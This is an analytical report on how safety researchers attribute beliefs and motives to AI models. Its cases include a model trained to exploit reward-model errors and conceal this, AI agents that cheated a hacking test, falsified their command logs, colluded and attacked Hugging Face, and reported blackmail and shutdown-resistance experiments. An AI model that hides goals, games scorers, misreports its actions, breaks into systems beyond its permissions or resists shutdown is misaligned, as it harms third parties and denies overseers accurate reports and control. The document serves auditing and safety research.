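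Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to the documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it for exploiting 47 of these errors and teaching it not to reveal its reasons.

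A model with 47 separate habits would behave the same way on those 47 errors, so the researchers looked at the other five. The model had read about them, but nobody had rewarded it for exploiting them. It exploited them much more often after the training. It also responded to errors it had first read about in the prompt. After reading in a news article that reward models liked blocks of computer code, it sometimes put an unnecessary one into its answer to a question about solar panels. Articles about the tastes of other groups, such as mathematicians, had less effect. Copies of the model that had not read the invented documents showed much less of this behaviour. Unlike a collection of habits, a desire to please reward models, together with beliefs about what pleases them, explains all these results.

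Four teams then audited the model without knowing how it had been trained. They had to explain one odd behaviour, a tendency to end poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list any other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to the supposed errors of reward models and identify more than 90% of the errors.

| Team | What the team used | Researcher-hours before the key discovery | Result |
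|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training data and the model's internals | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Training data and the model's internals | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Training data and the model's replies | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | The model's replies only | More than 70, without making it | Failed |

Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and checked which sparse autoencoder features activated. One of these features led the team to the invented documents. Team 3 wrote the start of the model's reply as a private note about what it should remember not to mention. The model sometimes completed the note with references to reward models. These would have led the team to the documents, but it had already found them through a lucky search for a name.

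The first team's speed is weaker evidence for looking inside the model than it seems, because Marks and colleagues later found an invented document without using the audited model at all. They searched the training data for text similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and the document came 20th in the results. Internal features did have an advantage when an auditor had only an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, because searches based on examples usually failed.

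Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. From the replies alone, it could not rule out that the developer had trained the model to show each quirk directly. The training data would have helped to exclude that explanation, because it contained no examples of some of the quirks. Here, two accounts of the model's desires fitted its observable behaviour, and deciding between them required facts about the model's history.

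The planted goal may have been unusually easy to find for a team with access to the training data. Only one document in 10,000 discussed the supposed errors, but those documents stated them openly. A goal that emerged by accident from ordinary training might not leave such explicit evidence to search for. The teams also differed in size and experience, so the hours in the table are a poor guide to which method is best.

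When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own, the imaginary user revealed something about the reward models' errors in 1.2% of conversations, and the assistant did so in 0.2%. When the model instead continued a passage of ordinary prose about the assistant, it revealed this information in 11.4% of samples. The knowledge is apparently available to several characters, while the tendency to conceal it belongs mainly to the usual assistant. An auditor who questions only the assistant may therefore miss it, because training has taught that character to conceal it.

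*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that audits in general take a great deal of researchers' time, and that a clean result doesn't prove the auditors found everything. Planted goals help with the second problem by showing what a given method misses. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public model that exploits reward models' errors and hides this, so that other researchers could try their methods on it.

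### Testing only for harmful behaviour

Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that developers could give up on attributing beliefs and desires to models and test only for harm. Testers could count false statements regardless of what the model believes, or check whether it behaves differently when the signs of a test are more obvious.

This would make the bridge case simple. The model assured a council that a cracked bridge was safe. The bridge is just as dangerous whether the assurance was a lie, a mistake or a performance. Testers who disagree about whether models have minds could still agree on the count, and a company couldn't excuse the result by saying its model meant no harm. Developers can deal with some kinds of misleading behaviour this way. For instance, they can measure how often a model flatters its users and train it to do so less, without deciding whether it intends to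 mislead anyone.

But a developer can't work out what to fix from a count of false statements. Suppose two models each inspect 1,000 reports and approve ten unsafe bridges. The first misreads technical drawings. The second reads them correctly but approves unsafe bridges when a builder is paying. Clearer drawings would help the first model but not the second. Selling the system to more builders would make only the second more dangerous. A tester could discover the difference with another behavioural test, by changing who pays, but she would be unlikely to think of it unless she had considered that the model might know the bridges were unsafe.

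An interpretationist would say that if the tester runs enough tests of this kind, she is still attributing beliefs and desires to the model. A representationalist would disagree, because two models could pass all the same tests for different internal reasons. But on both views, a harm count leaves out most of the evidence if it doesn't record who is paying, who is listening and what the model has read.

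Testing only for harm works worst when a model has a hidden goal. Putting chocolate in a lasagne isn't dangerous, and three teams found the goal behind it without first finding any dangerous behaviour. If a model behaved well in tests because it wanted its developer to release it, it would do nothing harmful in those tests.

Attributing beliefs and desires to models also has drawbacks. The tests take longer and their results are easier to dispute, and a developer who mistakes role-play for lying may work for months to train away a motive the model never had. Counting the unsafe bridges a system approves is enough to decide whether to withdraw it. But to judge whether a well-behaved model will stay that way when nobody is checking, a developer needs to know why it has behaved well so far.

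## How safety reports should state what a model believes or wants

Investigators also need to know a model's reasons after it has behaved badly. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A report from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sets out what three outside researchers learned from the agents' records (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In an attitude report covering hundreds of agents at once, they judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' test, and not by stealing the answers.

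### The evidence for a motive

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. For an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, no attack on the specified weakness can work. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the right flag without attacking the program.

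The agents could then have submitted the flag and received full marks. Instead, they spent days on schemes to make it look as if they had obtained it properly. They had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts, but OpenAI's version didn't check them. This is good evidence that the agents held a false belief, because their schemes can be explained by a mistake about the scorer but not by how the test was actually scored. The same reasoning applies when researchers plant false claims in models.

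The motive for attacking Hugging Face is harder to establish. Agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked but might also contain solutions. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason each agent seemed to have.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
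|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two labels, so the labels alone don't show which reason mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol also picked a main motive for each agent, choosing the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. If 15 of the agents it labelled as mainly interested in the scorer were actually after solutions or records, the two motives would be tied. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, and they say these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

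Other facts support their judgement. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little use for a solution. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

Some agents may have joined mainly because others were joining. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time took part, and a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent following the others might still have written down their reason as its own. Other agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting.

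The investigators call their answers preliminary and say they are less confident than they would be about a simpler incident. One reason is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to analyse the transcripts, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. The investigators did not catch it lying but admit they might not have noticed. They also couldn't use the main model, an unreleased one that OpenAI had deactivated. This meant they couldn't change one thing and run the same agents again, which is how most of the tests in earlier sections separate one motive from another.

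### When written reasoning is evidence

Most of the evidence for the motive is the agents' written reasoning. Chalmers thinks that at best this reasoning could serve as a ready-made record of a model's attitudes, because it already consists of sentences. But he points out that it often gives a false account of why a model said something and probably leaves out many of the attitudes involved.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, discuss an experiment that measured such omissions. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, for example in the question's metadata. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but they mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 20% to 30% of cases.

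A model may have a motive that it doesn't mention. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 25% of the cases where it relied on one, and never otherwise. An auditor initially puts the probability that the model relied on a hint at 50%. If the model doesn't mention one, that probability falls only to 0.375/0.875, or about 43%. A mention would raise it to 100%. Real mentions are less conclusive, because models sometimes make up their reasons.

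This also affects METR's finding, from its scans, that agents often wrote about getting past automatic security checks but only rarely, and weakly, about escaping detection by people. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a description that made it sound like a routine diagnostic. Still, the lack of written plans to deceive people is probably better evidence than a missing mention was in the hint experiment, because a hint can influence an answer in a single step, while an agent working on a complicated scheme for days is likely to need notes.

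A model's failure to mention a hint is also weak evidence of concealment. Some researchers have treated such omissions as a sign that models hide their real reasons. Summerfield and colleagues object that nobody knows how often an honest model would leave a hint out, so there is no baseline to compare with the observed rate of omissions.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning reveals a plan to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and Summerfield and colleagues mention evidence of this. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, which may be why the agents planned so openly to falsify the record of their actions. A scorer that could read the whole transcript would have seen these plans, and an agent writing to impress the scorer would have left them out, so the agents'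 openness is a reason to take their reasoning seriously.

In this incident, the agents' reasoning was sometimes more reliable than the record of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents altered the record of at least one command to show a result the command never produced. One agent then wrote that the fake had worked. Anyone who followed the usual advice to trust actions over words would have been misled. The fakes investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones.

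The agents' written reasoning also takes some interpretation, because it contains fragments such as "Need decide" and "Team asks test". When the investigators paraphrased it, they put angle brackets around any part whose meaning they were unsure of. Other safety reports could easily do the same, so that readers can see which parts are guesses.

The best way to check whether a model acts for the reason it gives is to change its written reasoning and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose an agent in a sealed copy of the test writes that it needs the scorer's code and should join the attack to get it. Researchers could replace that reasoning with a note that another agent has already posted the code, add the code itself, and let the agent continue. If it joins anyway and gives a new reason, the first reason probably wasn't why it chose to join.

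### The case against mentalistic language

Summerfield and his colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that research on "scheming" (secretly pursuing goals that developers don't want) has repeated the mistakes of an earlier field. In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists tried to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The researchers didn't work out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk, but Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange. Terrace recorded all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

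Summerfield and colleagues find similar anecdotes about AI. One comes from the system card for GPT-4, the document in which the developer describes the model and its risks. According to the card, the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. People who retell the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much else the researcher suggested.

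Summerfield and colleagues also criticise experiments that lack a suitable comparison. In some studies, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to let itself be shut down. The model sometimes carries on with the task, and readers conclude that it wants to survive. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about something harmless, such as telling it to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If its behaviour is as inconsistent there, the shutdown result may show only how models handle conflicting instructions.

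Their last complaint is about wording. The table compares three of the phrases they criticise with what the researchers observed.

| Published wording | Observation |
|---|---|
| Models "often know when they are being evaluated" | Models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations better than chance |
| Models engage in "spontaneous deception" | A model wrote favourable comments for a company on request, then left this out when asked to report unethical requests |
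| Models are "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions" | A model blackmailed an employee in an invented scenario that offered no other way to reach its goal |

Each phrase might be true, but the observation beside it isn't enough to show that. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without having any information about whether its own computer is indoors. Similarly, a model that recognises other tests may not recognise that it is taking one. The second model may not have thought the request unethical. The third observation is weak evidence of what the model would do if it had a less drastic option.

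These are good objections to particular inferences, but they don't require researchers to stop using words such as "belief". Summerfield and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to attribute such states to a model from its behaviour. They also doubt that a model which can play any role has attitudes of its own, but that doubt counts mainly against claims about the model as a whole, and less against those about particular instances.

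The Hugging Face findings meet some of these demands. Obedience to the prompt is a poor explanation for the attack on the company, because the agents' instructions limited them to the specified weakness and METR found no agent that decided the attack was an intended part of the test. The investigators also give counts alongside their quotations, and they describe reasoning as "apparent" and report what agents "expressed". But they had no comparison group, and GPT-5.6 Sol picked out many of the examples.

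The investigators use their strongest wording for altruism. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own test so that others could learn from the result, and the investigators see "substantial peer altruism" in their reasoning. But several of these agents believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. One wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", in which case it had little to lose. Another wrote that it should "obey" the collective, which sounds more like following orders than altruism. A few did write that they would gain nothing and wanted to help. To separate these motives, researchers could ask for the same sacrifice from agents that still expect to pass, and have the request come from an agent with no authority over them.

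### From thought logs to a reporting standard

Chalmers hopes for a running log of a system's attitudes, a project he calls thought logging, which is a good starting point for better reports. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Lewis had already suggested a format for such entries. Each entry records who has the attitude, whether it is a belief or a desire, its degree, the time, and the proposition, stated in either the interpreter's language or the subject's.

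Chalmers would also like the log to record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. No log could list every implicit belief, but a safety report needs to list only the attitudes its finding depends on.

Lewis's format gives the result of an interpretation but leaves out the evidence for it, so the standard below adds that evidence. The standard is original to this report, though it draws on Lewis, Chalmers and the critics.

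| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Holder | Which instances, conversations, characters or weights have the attitude |
| Content | The attitude and the whole proposition it is about |
| Strength | How strong the attitude is, and compared with what |
| Conditions | When researchers observed it, and what they varied |
| Evidence | The actions, written reasoning, internal measurements or training records behind the claim, and who interpreted them |
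| Rivals | The other explanations that the evidence leaves open |
| Prediction | A result that would count against the claim |

A report should first name the holder of the belief or desire, because two instances of one model can want different things. It should then state the content as a full proposition, because a phrase such as "wanted information about the scorer" is ambiguous. The agent might want to learn for itself how the scorer works, or it might want the whole group to learn. If it only wanted to learn for itself, it should lose interest once its own run is about to end. But agents often passed on their notes just before they finished, and some left behind programs that would report on the scorer after they had stopped running. This suggests that those agents wanted the group to learn.

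A report should state separately how strong a desire is, what share of agents have it, and how sure the investigators are, because these are easy to confuse. When METR reports that about 60% of the agents had the scorer as their main motive, the figure is the share of agents, and it doesn't measure how much any one of them wanted the information or how sure the investigators are. For strength, a comparison such as "more than it wanted solutions" is usually enough. Giving an exact utility would overstate the evidence, because different combinations of credence and utility can explain the same choices.

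Friedman and Duede, who propose studying models as conversational agents, provide a useful checklist of four conditions that researchers can vary: the training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available, and the contents of the context window. An attribution that holds when all four change deserves more confidence than one tested in a single setting. A report should also state which of these the researchers did not vary, because the attribution is most likely to fail when those conditions change.

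A newspaper might summarise the motive finding by saying that the AI hacked Hugging Face because it wanted to know how its test was marked. A version that meets the standard is longer:

During the busiest hour of July 11, 100 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. As far as the investigators could tell, all were instances of two OpenAI models. About 60 seem to have mainly wanted the agents on the message board to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked, and about 30 seem to have mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI model made these judgements from the agents' written reasoning and actions. The investigators did not check the judgements in detail and could not run the main model again under other conditions. Some agents may have joined mainly because others had asked them to or were already taking part. If the claim about the 60 agents is right, giving similar agents the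 scorer's code should keep more of them out of the attack than giving them other agents' records with everything about scoring removed.

The prediction compares two groups because most of the agents seemed to have both motives. If researchers gave out only the scorer's code and the agents attacked anyway, the desire for records might have been enough to make them join, so the result wouldn't show which desire was stronger. With two groups, researchers can see which gift keeps more agents out of the attack. If the records did, that would be evidence against the claim. If neither gift made much difference, following the crowd would be a better explanation.

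Researchers would have to run this experiment in a sealed simulation. While the main model is unavailable, they could run it only on GPT-5.6 Sol. A positive result would then support the claim directly for about 5% of the agents and only by analogy for the rest.

Seven items would be too many to include in every sentence of a long safety report. Most could go in a table at the end, as long as the main text names the holder and the most serious rival explanation. If the writers can't fill in the last row, they should describe what the model did without attributing a belief or desire.

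### Which decisions depend on motives

Many urgent decisions don't depend on what a model wanted. A company that finds its agents inside another firm's systems should cut off their access, cancel the stolen passwords and warn the victim. It should also close the message board, whether the agents used it to learn about the scorer or to help other agents.

The choice of a lasting remedy, however, depends on why the agents joined the attack. If they mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked, developers could remove much of the temptation by telling them and by taking impossible tasks out of the test. If they joined because other agents asked them to, they might join the next attack even when their own tasks were easy. Developers would then do better to train agents to check who is entitled to give them orders. As with the two models that approved unsafe bridges, a count of incidents wouldn't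 show which remedy to try.

The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises what METR thinks an independent investigation of incidents like the Hugging Face attack should establish. Good records are enough to answer some of METR's questions, such as which models took part and which safeguards were active. Whether an agent took active steps to deceive people is partly a question about its intentions. METR would also ask whether the agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances, which its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack left out.

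Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can answer many of the most pressing questions about models by watching what they do in varied settings, without deciding whether the models have mental states. That would work for the question about worse behaviour if testers could create the relevant circumstances. They can simulate another company's server fairly easily, but it is much harder to simulate a chance to take over the developer's own systems that the model can't tell from a real one. For circumstances that nobody can test, developers still need an account of the model's reasons.

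The investigators faced a small version of this problem when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because they worried that it might shield the other agents. They could test this by mixing in invented transcripts that contain known misconduct and counting how many it reports. The count would be enough if the model couldn't distinguish the invented transcripts from the real ones. Otherwise, a high count might mean only that it reports misconduct when it can tell it is being tested.
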